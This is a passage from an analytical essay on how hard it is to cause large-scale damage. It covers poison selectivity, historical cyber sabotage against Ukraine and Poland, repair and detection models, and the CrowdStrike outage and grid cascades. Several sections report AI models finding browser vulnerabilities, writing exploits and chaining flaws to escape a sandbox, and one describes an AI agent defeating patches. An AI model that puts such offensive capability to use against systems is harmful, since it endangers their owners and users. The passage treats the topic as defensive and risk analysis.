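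The search for a sea lamprey poison gives a cleaner count. Sea lampreys are eel-like parasites that devastated the fish of the Great Lakes, and scientists wanted a compound that would kill their larvae in streams without significantly harming other animals or plants. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Lampricides and Sea Lamprey Control* says that they tested more than 6,000 compounds and found two, which is nearly 12 bits of optimisation. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *Could sea lamprey be eradicated from the Great Lakes?*, the lampreys and the other fish either all died or all survived in most of the tests, and in others only the other fish died. Only the two compounds were good enough to use, so weaker selectivity was presumably more common than 2 in 6,000.

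The main poison, TFM, disrupts the larvae's energy metabolism. *Control of invasive sea lampreys using the piscicides TFM and niclosamide* reports that it acts on other fish in the same way. The Great Lakes Fishery Commission's *Finding the Sea Lamprey's Kryptonite* explains that lampreys are more vulnerable because they have low levels of the enzymes that clear TFM from the body. The selectivity therefore depends heavily on how fast each animal clears the poison, and control crews have to apply it at a precise concentration. The selectivity is still imperfect, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Sea lamprey once devastated the Great Lakes, where are they now?* mentions exceptions among fish, insects and broadleaf plants. The lampreys have also survived, at less than a tenth of their peak numbers.

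### Crashing a program and controlling it

Random input can crash some programs, but a crash is of little use to an attacker who wants to read the owner's files or control the computer. The attacker needs the program to fail in one particular way and then follow their instructions. An *exploit* is code or data that uses a flaw to gain this kind of control.

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic measured the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 look for flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. It reported a serious one after 20 minutes. While the researchers were checking and reporting that flaw, the model found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. They eventually sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 security vulnerabilities found over two weeks.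 Mozilla rated 14 of these as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in all of 2025.

The researchers then gave the model the flaws they had reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. They ran this test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and the model succeeded in two cases. At that rate, getting from a known flaw to control took at least 7 bits, even for a model that was very good at finding flaws. Both exploits also depended on a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual defences, including the sandbox, which limits the harm that a hijacked part of the browser can do.

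Ben Asher and colleagues didn't expect the gap to last long, and by April 2026 it had narrowed sharply. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release, according to the Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Opus 4.6 had found about a twelfth as many. The number of working Firefox exploits rose from two to 181, about 90 times as many. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws into exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox.

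The 181 successes may include repeats with the same flaw, so dividing 181 by 271 would not give the share of flaws that the model could exploit. Still, exploits increased much more than discoveries did, as one would expect if taking control requires more search than causing a crash and the newer model is better at searching. The extra bits hinder a weak optimiser far more than a strong one, so they give little lasting protection if attackers can switch to a better model.

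### Narrow and indiscriminate sabotage

A government that sabotages a rival's computers usually wants to spare its own. The computer virus Stuxnet targeted the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) cites forensic evidence that it took five years to develop. It damaged centrifuges but also spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

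NotPetya took about six months to prepare. Hackers attributed to Russian military intelligence released it in Ukraine in June 2017, and it irreversibly destroyed the data on the computers it reached. One anonymous expert who worked on the recovery estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It reduced the country's GDP for the year by about 0.5%. It spread to organisations in 65 countries, including the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

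Stuxnet took five years and NotPetya six months, but precision explains only part of the difference. Stuxnet also had to break physical machinery, which is harder than erasing data even when the attacker doesn't care which machinery breaks. NotPetya's makers also started from existing malicious software.

BadRabbit, which the same group released in October 2017, makes a better comparison because it used largely the same code, but this time the hackers made the damage reversible and stopped the program from spreading by itself. Development took twelve months, six more than NotPetya, and the program reached about 200 targets. Maschmeyer attributes the extra six months to the work of adding control, but by his own dates work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya. The group was therefore working on both for months, so the difference in time is weak evidence,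 much less convincing than the difference in scale.

BadRabbit had fewer victims than NotPetya, but they were not necessarily the intended ones. About 65% of them were in Russia, whereas 75% of NotPetya's were in Ukraine. The Russian victims may have been part of a decoy, since the hackers seem to have had separate access to the Ukrainian infrastructure they hit.

Maschmeyer explains such results by a *subversive trilemma*. Hackers work by secretly exploiting systems that other people designed and can repair. He compares their operations on three qualities:

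- **Speed** is how soon an operation produces its effects.
- **Intensity** is how severe those effects are and how many targets they reach.
- **Control** is how far the hackers command the system and what happens through it.

When hackers improve the speed, reach or control of an operation, they tend to make the other two worse. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target and are more likely to make mistakes. If they reach more targets, a victim is more likely to discover them. If they want to avoid collateral damage, they need more preparation and usually have to accept a smaller effect. Maschmeyer tested this idea on five operations against Ukraine.

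| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | About 2 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, election unaffected |
| Power grid in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to 6 hours |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Outage of 75 minutes, attempt at lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, uncontrolled spread abroad |
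| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, reversible damage |

The pattern fits the trilemma fairly well, but five cases from one conflict can't establish a general law, especially since one group carried out four of them. The Kyiv attack had the longest preparation and a very short outage. Maschmeyer can count it as highly intense only by judging what the software could have done instead of what it did. Later events in the same conflict mostly fit his argument. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) finds that most cyber operations in the full-scale war made no strategic difference, with several exceptions.

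Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts the trade-offs but denies that they are unique to secret operations. Bomber commanders in the Second World War also had to balance speed, scale and control. He would add secrecy as a fourth quantity, because hackers can choose how much of it to give up. The group that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange servers cared little about hiding and moved fast.

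Healey's more serious objection is that Maschmeyer neglects the cumulative effect of many small attacks and the case of a single attack that reaches many victims. In the SolarWinds intrusion, Russian hackers gained access to 18,000 organisations and then exploited somewhat more than a hundred. Being selective seems to take little effort when attackers can break into many systems first and choose their targets afterwards. This approach suits spying better than sabotage, because access alone need not break anything. Maschmeyer's theory covers only operations that disrupt or damage their targets.

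Maschmeyer answered in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that increasing the scale raises the risk of losing control. He asks what strategic goal a state could achieve by shutting down the internet, "except for creating mayhem". Another critic, Dave Aitel, complains that Maschmeyer and a co-author judge cyber operations by whether they have "significant strategic value", a standard with no clear definition.

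That standard measures an attack's value to the attacker, so it is a poor guide to how hard it is to cause harm. NotPetya did more damage than the other four operations but did Russia little good. It brought Russia sanctions and criminal charges against six intelligence officers, and Ukraine kept moving towards the European Union.

### Actors that do not care what else they break

An optimiser that is indifferent to what else it breaks does not need the extra optimisation that selectivity requires. Every action counts as sparing the rest, because there is nothing it has to spare, so the last term in the formula is zero. If the scientists at the Great Lakes had cared only about killing lampreys, any compound that killed both lampreys and fish would have been a success.

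Accidents show most clearly that damage takes less optimisation when it doesn't have to be selective. Maschmeyer (2021), in *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value*, describes the Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that its author meant as a harmless way to map the network. It spread out of control, used far more computing resources than intended and shut down most of the early internet. Its author didn't have to work out how to hit the right machines, because he wasn't trying to damage any.

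Damage that doesn't have to spare anything still has other requirements. Bleach kills only the cells it reaches, so somebody has to get it to them. The Morris worm's author had to write a program that copied itself between computers, which a random process or a very weak AI agent couldn't be expected to do.

Most people who want to do harm also want to spare something. They may hope to survive, keep their money or protect their own country, and each such condition adds back some of the bits of optimisation. The simple trading program doesn't have to spare anything, so selectivity gives no protection against a market crash that it helps to cause.

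A weak optimiser that aims for selective damage can also be dangerous, because a failed attempt can still do damage. Chemists can test and reject thousands of poisons in a laboratory, where the failures kill only some fish. There is no such trial for a program released onto a live network, so someone who wants to affect only a few machines may disable hundreds of thousands if they lack the skill to confine it.

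## Damage against defence and repair

Most of the calculations so far concerned systems that nobody defended or repaired. For example, nobody locked the machine with 50 pairs of parts, noticed that parts were going missing or replaced them. Most systems that people depend on are defended and repaired, so the argument's second step can fail even for a target that is easy to break, because defences can prevent the damage and repairs can reverse it.

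*Prevention* blocks an action before it has any effect, as a lock does, so the attacker has to find an action that nothing blocks. *Detection* means noticing an attack in time to stop it, which forces the attacker to stay hidden or finish quickly. *Repair* restores the function after it is lost, so an attacker who wants lasting damage must break things faster than others can fix them, or stop the repairs. *Adaptation* changes the system so that the same attack fails next time, so the attacker must search for a new one.

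### A response for every disturbance

Prevention is difficult for a reason that Ashby's law of requisite variety makes precise. *Variety* is the number of different things that can happen. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article from the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the law as:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of disturbances that can hit a system, V(R) is the variety of responses its regulator can make, and V(E) is the variety left in what the regulator is trying to hold steady. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather. If each variety is measured as a logarithm, subtracting V(R) and K from V(D) gives the minimum V(E). With 16 kinds of disturbance (4 bits), four responses (2 bits) and no buffering, at least 2 bits remain, which means at least four different outcomes. If only one of those is acceptable,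 some disturbances will lead to unacceptable outcomes.

An attacker who can choose the disturbance has an advantage, because they need only one kind of attack that the defender can't answer. The defender therefore needs an adequate response to every kind.

The law assumes that if a regulator responds in the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different results. Many useful responses instead give the same result for different disturbances. Restoring a computer from a backup produces the same working computer whether a virus, a power cut or an employee's mistake ruined it. This is a dissipative action, like the mechanic resetting every part from the manual. Principia Cybernetica Web concedes this with the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement. Those two actions are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in quite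 a complex environment.

The attacker's advantage also depends on knowing which attack will work. Suppose a defender can stop 99 of 100 kinds of attack. Someone who knows the remaining kind succeeds at the first attempt, but someone choosing at random has a 1% chance, so finding it takes 6.6 bits. An attacker who can keep choosing at random will eventually get in, but if one failure in five leads to arrest, the chance of ever getting in is about 5%.

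### Escaping notice at every step

Detection can reverse the advantage, because an attack with many steps gives the defender many chances to interrupt it. If a plan has ten steps and each escapes notice with probability 0.8, the whole plan escapes with probability:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

A careful attacker who is good at hiding each step is therefore likely to fail. This obstacle looks smaller in bits, since each step adds about 0.3 bits and all ten add 3.2. But that figure assumes the attacker already knows the ten steps and can carry them out. A weak AI agent that also has a 20% chance of failing at each step would complete the plan about 1% of the time.

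The 11% figure assumes that the steps are independent, that noticing any one of them stops the attack, and that the attacker gets one attempt. The first assumption may be badly wrong. If 80% of companies didn't monitor their networks at all and the other 20% noticed everything, any given step would still escape notice with probability 0.8, but the full plan would succeed 80% of the time, because a company that missed the first step would miss the rest.

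Repeated attempts matter about as much. Twenty independent attempts at 11% each give roughly a 90% chance of at least one success. But if the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the attacker's next chance, the probability of at least one success never rises above about 20%, however many times the attacker tries. This limit doesn't apply to a process that attacks thousands of separate targets whose defenders don't learn about the other attacks.

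### Outrunning repair

A simple model shows what repair demands of the attacker. Every part of a system is either working or broken. Working parts fail at rate λ, and broken parts return to work at rate μ. If B is the broken share, it changes at the rate:

dB/dt = λ(1 − B) − μB

It stops changing when failures and repairs balance, which happens at:

B = λ / (λ + μ)

If each working part fails once a year on average and a repair takes a tenth of a year, then the failure rate λ is 1 per year, the repair rate μ is 10 per year, and about 9% of the parts are broken at any time. An attacker who wants half of them broken has to make the failure rate ten times higher or repair ten times slower. These two strategies are equivalent in the model because the fraction of broken parts depends only on the ratio of λ to μ. In practice, slowing repair may be much easier if it depends on a few crews, a store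 of spare parts or one set of backups.

A single strike does little lasting damage, however large it is. If an attacker breaks every part at once and then stops, the broken share falls back towards 9%, and half of the excess over that level disappears in about 23 days.

Repair is especially effective when combined with redundancy. If each part in the machine with 50 pairs has a 9% chance of being broken, the machine is out of action about 34% of the time. Making repair ten times faster reduces that to 0.5%. The earlier figure of 12 random removals assumed that nobody replaced parts between removals.

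All this assumes that there are enough repairers. If a system has 100 parts but its crew can mend only 50 a year, about half of the parts will be broken in the long run, even if each repair is quick. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the repair of software flaws as this kind of queue. If people find flaws faster than an organisation can check, fix and test them, finding more does little for security, and the organisation needs more repair capacity or fewer connections between its systems. The model does not cover damage wide enough to disable the repairers themselves, which matters most for the recovery of a whole civilisation.

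### Power cuts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The American government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, reports that the attacks came within 30 minutes of one another and attributes them to the Russian state. Three other organisations also had intruders in their networks, but their operations were not affected.

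SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) estimates that the attackers could have spent six months or more inside the networks before they acted. Maschmeyer's count of 19 months covers the whole preparation. The analysts thought the attackers' greatest strength was this long reconnaissance, which let them coordinate many steps across several sites, rather than their tools.

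The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, which they could do without diagnosing what the attackers had done to the computers. The attackers had also disabled equipment that the companies would have needed, and the American investigators judged that they did this to interfere with restoration. In terms of the model, they were trying to lower μ as well as raise λ.

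The power supply returned the same day, but the companies' operations were still constrained when the investigators reported two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of consumers, but they note that the companies probably considered it high or critical.

### Sabotage in Poland

The attackers who struck Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, accomplished even less. CERT Polska, one of the country's official response teams, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). It calls the attackers' aim purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson.

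The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. The attackers had enough access that they might have disrupted generation too, so the mild result was not entirely due to the defenders. Even so, CERT Polska found that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national system. Spare capacity acted as a buffer, the K in Ashby's law, and protected the grid without anyone having to respond to the attack.

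Investigators found suspicious activity in the large plant's network from as early as March. The plant's security software recorded some of it, including a likely theft of passwords, but intruders were active in the network again late in the year. (The investigators couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible for both periods.) When the intruders tried to destroy the plant's data, the software blocked them, which was enough to save the heating. This is a good reason to doubt that noticing one step of an attack ends it.

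A smaller plant, supplying heat to 50,000 residents, came closer to failure. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers began exploring the route into its network on 18 December and worked through 11 steps. On 29 December they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Operators began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still active in the network, where they stayed until after 10 a.m. The attackers made some changes only to delay recovery, but the outage was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

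The staff repaired the plant before they knew that anyone had attacked it. Maintenance was under way that day, and they at first blamed the interruption on a contractor's mistake. They reset the affected controllers and reloaded the saved programs, which works whether the cause is sabotage or a mistake. But the reset also deleted records that investigators could have used to work out what had happened. Fast repair can therefore make it harder to adapt after an attack.

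In both countries, capable and well-prepared attackers caused short interruptions at most. This is evidence that repair makes a large difference, but it comes from two campaigns against power systems whose operators knew how to run and restore them. The effects of NotPetya lasted much longer because victims without a clean copy of their data could not restore it.

### Why attacks are rare

If destruction were as easy as the second step suggests, we might expect much more of it. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, written in 2010 after a failed car bombing in New York, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked why there had been so few attacks in the United States since 2001. Weapons and crowded targets are easy to find, so the difficulty of making bombs is not the obvious explanation.

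Part of Schneier's answer is that "the actual attack is the easiest part". Plotters have to recruit people, get materials, make a plan, hold the conspiracy together and avoid arrest, with most of the surrounding population against them. Every extra person or week adds an opportunity for a mistake. He thinks that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 only just succeeded. This is the same reasoning as in the ten-step calculation, and it applies mainly to ambitious plots. Schneier accepts that a lone attacker who doesn't care about surviving could do a lot of harm after a few days of planning.

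He gives more weight to another explanation, that there are very few terrorists. Those who exist may also see little value in small attacks, since they want to impress their supporters. He made the same argument about the absence of a large terrorist cyberattack in an essay reprinted in Security Boulevard's *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?* (2018). The essay quotes another security specialist, Rob Graham, who suggests that the people who want to commit such attacks and the people with the skills for them are mostly different groups.

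Attacks may be rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, so their rarity is weak evidence that damage is difficult. The same targets could be quite easy to damage. A scarcity of terrorists also doesn't make processes that cause harm unintentionally any less dangerous. A trading program that sells into a falling market, for example, can cause harm without a group of conspirators having to work together.

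### What happens when both sides invest more

The balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this in 2019 for several kinds of conflict. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result that, in cybersecurity, additional investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

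A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of each other. The defender immediately fixes every flaw they find. The attacker gets in by finding at least one that the defender missed, which has probability:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

The two sides are equally skilled at every value of p. When p is 1%, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time, because neither side finds much. The attacker's chance rises to 61% when p is 10% and to 94% when p is 50%. It then falls to 61% when p is 90% and to 9.5% when p is 99%, because the defender has left almost nothing to find.

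The fall at the end depends on defenders fixing the flaws as well as finding them. If they fix only 90% of the flaws they find, the attacker's chance at p = 99% is about 68% rather than 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that no new flaws appear, although programmers add them all the time, and it assumes that defenders invest at all. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will trivially have the advantage over an organisation that invests nothing, which realistically describes many small firms.

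This pattern has exceptions. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, with missiles probably favouring attack. The paper suggests that biology may contain similar cases, since even a very good AI system for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. The defender cannot remove the flaw in that case because it is in the human body.

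*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use "offence-defence balance" for several different quantities, including the incentive to attack, the amount of damage and the relative difficulty for each side. One of these can favour the attacker while another favours the defender. In the Ukrainian case, for example, the attackers overcame the companies' defences quite thoroughly but cut off power for only a few hours.

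### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, so software is now a test of what happens when search improves faster than repair. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. A month later, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that progress in security now depended on how quickly people could verify and patch flaws, and no longer on how quickly they could find them.

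Volunteers maintain much open-source software, where repairs lag behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) reports that its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in this software by 2 November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed about 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or 12%. The company describes human review as the slowest step.

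In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the small number of patches: the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had only just begun, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load on overworked maintainers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the 90-day period explained less, although many of the reports were still recent. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and objected that Anthropic had not released enough detail for others to check its data.

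Slow patching matters more if attackers are getting faster. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* cites industry reports that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, while the median time organisations took to finish patching rose from 32 days to 43. These figures mostly describe the period before Mythos Preview, so its many vulnerability reports cannot have caused the slowdown in patching.

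*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a race between attackers and defenders in which the number of attackers pursuing a flaw grows for as long as the flaw stays open. Doubling a delay can therefore more than double the harm. If the number of attackers doubled every week (an invented rate), an 11-day delay in patching would roughly triple it. Faster patching isn't sufficient in the model, because defenders can't patch flaws they haven't found. If discovery is slow, attackers can still get ahead.

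Patches can also fail. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), one AI agent changed a program's code to close a flaw and another tried to get in again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had made a change. In one of those wins, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way round it. The rounds came from continuing sessions against the same opponents, so they were not independent, and 98% is not the general failure rate of patches. The result does show that a repair may give little protection if the attacker can study it and adapt.

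Other evidence favours defenders. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, which announced the 271 fixes to Firefox, argues that making flaws easier to find removes an old advantage of attackers. When finding a flaw took months of expert work, an attacker could concentrate on finding one, while the defender had to worry about all of them. If both can find nearly all the flaws, the defender can fix them first. This is the extreme case of the calculation with ten flaws. Schneier on Security agrees that the technology favours defenders, if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

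*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tested whether the surge in discovered flaws slowed repair. It measured how long software companies took to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes on reports from independent researchers. Companies in Project Glasswing did not slow down relative to other companies, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The comparison group makes this better evidence than a raw count of patches. But the data cover only flaws that the companies had fixed and disclosed, so they would not show a growing backlog of unfixed ones.

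The two sets of results may differ because different people were fixing the flaws. Glasswing partners employ engineers to fix their own products, while volunteers who maintain a free software library do not have that help. Anthropic reports the same contrast, and says businesses using one of its publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks largely because they were fixing their own code.

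So far, attackers have not exploited flaws in proportion to the number found. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google figures showing that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed during the year. Exploitation did increase, from 127 flaws in the whole of 2025 to 141 in eight months of 2026, or about two-thirds more per month. One explanation, from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), is that attackers often use stolen passwords or flaws that are already public, so making new flaws easier to find doesn't remove their main constraint.

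The time after a patch comes out is especially dangerous because attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was, which saves them most of the search. Google's researchers suspect that most of the growth in exploitation involves flaws that are already public, and that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw, and a group exploited it within four days of its disclosure. A patch protects only the people who install it, and those who wait may be in more danger than they were before anyone found the flaw.

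## Small causes of large damage

The argument's third step holds only if some small acts have very large effects before anyone can stop them or repair the harm. This can happen if other people have already built the means of destruction, if each failure causes further failures, or if the harmful thing makes copies of itself.

### Supplying the last few bits

A *trigger* is an existing arrangement that turns a small act into a large effect. The nuclear arsenals of the Cold War are an example. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The usual explanation is that sunlight on high clouds had registered on a satellite as launches. If so, the cause of the alarm involved no optimisation.

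Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says people credit him with preventing a mistaken retaliation that could have led to a large-scale nuclear war.

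Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks Petrov gets too much credit for averting a nuclear war. He told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything on the basis of the alerts. They went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. The leadership would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. It would have decided to fire only after direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account of the procedure is convincing, but nobody knows how closely frightened leaders would have followed it.

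If he is right, the sunlight met only the first of several conditions for a war. Suppose a false alarm has to get past four independent checks and gets past each one time in ten (an invented figure). About one false alarm in 10,000 would then lead to a launch, so the checks add 13 bits. They would add fewer bits if the same error could get past several of them. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles would not have helped in 1979, when American computers warned of 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the United States prepared its nuclear bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports showed that the alarm was false.

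In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file that crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

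CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it new rules for detecting them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one set of rules caused the crash. In February the company had released a feature whose definition listed 21 inputs, although the program supplied only 20. The first four sets of rules accepted anything as the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. On 19 July one of two new sets required a particular value there. When the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had passed the new rules because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

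One of the six sets of rules that CrowdStrike had released for this feature crashed the machines it was meant to protect. Judging from that very small sample, somebody who could already issue the rules needed only about 2.6 bits of optimisation to cause the crash. An outsider would first have had to break into the company's update system, which would presumably have taken many more bits.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) confirms that computers that came online later were unharmed. Those that had already crashed needed repair. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines running the software had returned to about 99% of its earlier level, so even this very large failure was mostly over within ten days.

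### Who supplied the rest

Missiles and update systems take a great deal of design, which raises the question of whether to count that design as part of the optimisation needed for the damage. The total splits into two parts:

−log₂ P(trigger exists and goes off) = −log₂ P(trigger exists) − log₂ P(it goes off, given that it exists)

The term for the trigger's existence measures the optimisation stored in the trigger, and can be very large. For example, naming 8.5 million particular computers out of at least 850 million would take about 69 million bits. The faulty file contained none of that information, which CrowdStrike's customers had supplied over the years by installing the software.

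The gap between the optimisation needed to build something and to destroy it is smaller if we count the work of designing the weapon. A nuclear missile is at least as hard to design as most of the things it could destroy, so when one destroys a city that took centuries to build, the cause is not simple.

An assessment of risk should leave out the optimisation that went into building the missiles. They already exist, so the probability that they exist is 1 and their term in the formula is 0 bits. A weak optimiser has to supply only the remaining bits. For the same reason, Yudkowsky's switch that decides the fate of the world takes one bit to set.

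Stored optimisation multiplies the effects of useful and harmful actions alike, including mistakes. The system that delivered CrowdStrike's faulty rules also delivered useful ones, and a button can start a water pump as easily as it can launch a missile. The builders of such a system have some control over how many bits of optimisation are still needed to cause damage, and the Soviet checks added some. CrowdStrike had been sending these rules to all its customers at once, and has since begun to try them on a small group first. A mistake like the one in July would then crash only that group's machines, if someone noticed in time.

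### How failures spread

Large failures can also happen without a trigger that anyone designed. In a *cascade*, each part that fails overloads or disables others.

Suppose ten identical power lines share a load equally, and each can carry 100 units. If each is carrying 95, losing any one leaves the other nine with 105.6 units each, and they all fail. If each is carrying 85, two lines must be lost before the rest fail, and if each is carrying 70, four must be. Whether a small failure becomes a large one therefore depends mostly on the lines' spare capacity at the time, which the person who disables a line has little influence over.

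Failures can also spread between systems that depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with examples such as power stations and the computers that control them, which in turn need the stations' electricity. In the model, each station depends on one computer and each computer on one station, and a station or computer works only if it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network.

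Removing some power stations at random cuts others off from the main cluster, so they stop working too. The computers that relied on the failed stations lose power, which breaks up the communication network and isolates more computers. The stations those computers controlled then fail, and the process continues until no more stations or computers are lost.

A single random network holds together while its nodes keep more than one link each on average, but two networks that depend on each other in this way need an average of 2.4554. With an average of four links per node, the pair survives the random removal of only 39% of its nodes, compared with 75% for a single network. The pair also fails abruptly. A single network's main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before the threshold and almost none just after it.

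In the model, hubs also make networks more vulnerable to random failures, whereas the earlier finding was that hubs help a network withstand them. A hub in one network may depend on a minor node in the other, which random failures can easily cut off. Among networks with the same average number of links, those with large hubs therefore collapse sooner.

Buldyrev and colleagues write that the failure of a small fraction of nodes may fragment two interdependent networks. Their figures support this only for networks that are already close to the threshold for collapse. With an average of 2.5 links per node, losing about 2% of the nodes is enough, but with four links it takes a loss of 39%. The model also assumes that a node always fails when the node it depends on fails. But when the 2015 attack left Ukrainian power companies without their usual computer control, their staff restored the supply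 by hand.

### Which power lines matter

A much more realistic study suggests that most small failures in a power grid stay small. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 data sets covering different years, seasons and levels of demand.

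Each trial began by removing three lines at random. The model calculated how power would flow through the remaining lines and which would overheat first. It switched that line off, as automatic protection would, and recalculated the flows, repeating this until no line was overloaded. If part of the grid had become disconnected, the model also adjusted generation and cut off some customers to balance supply and demand.

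Only 10.8% of the links in the network ever failed through overload, and about a fifth of those, 2.16% of all links, accounted for about 85% of overload failures. In one data set for Texas, 5,000 trials produced 2,257 overload failures. At least 55% of the trials therefore produced none, and the true share is probably higher because a single trial can produce many.

In one trial, however, three initial failures grew to 254. Cascades that cut off at least 300 megawatts tended to start with failures that were close to one another and near the small set of vulnerable lines. The average size of a cascade also varied by a factor of ten to a hundred between operating conditions. Few lines were vulnerable in all of those conditions, so an attacker would need to know the state of the grid that day to choose targets well.

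Records of real failures show a similar pattern. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter grouped 8,864 line outages in the north-western United States into 5,227 events, an average of only 1.7 outages per event. The national records they used list 93 blackouts of at least 300 megawatts between 1984 and 2006, or about four a year. Storms and operators' mistakes can cause such blackouts without anyone searching for weak points, because they recur for decades and eventually hit lines whose failure, in that day's conditions, sets off a cascade. But 300 megawatts was only about 0.5% of demand in the Texas data set, so many of the cascades counted as large were still far from disabling a region.

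The small number of lines that matter also helps defenders, because the same lines will tend to fail again. The researchers suggest strengthening lines that overloaded and failed in earlier cascades, but warn that this could make other lines vulnerable.

### Things that copy themselves

A saboteur normally needs more resources to do more damage, but a process that copies itself gathers them as it spreads. A program that doubled its number of copies every hour (a hypothetical rate) would spread from one computer to about 8.4 million in 23 hours, as long as it kept finding computers it could enter.

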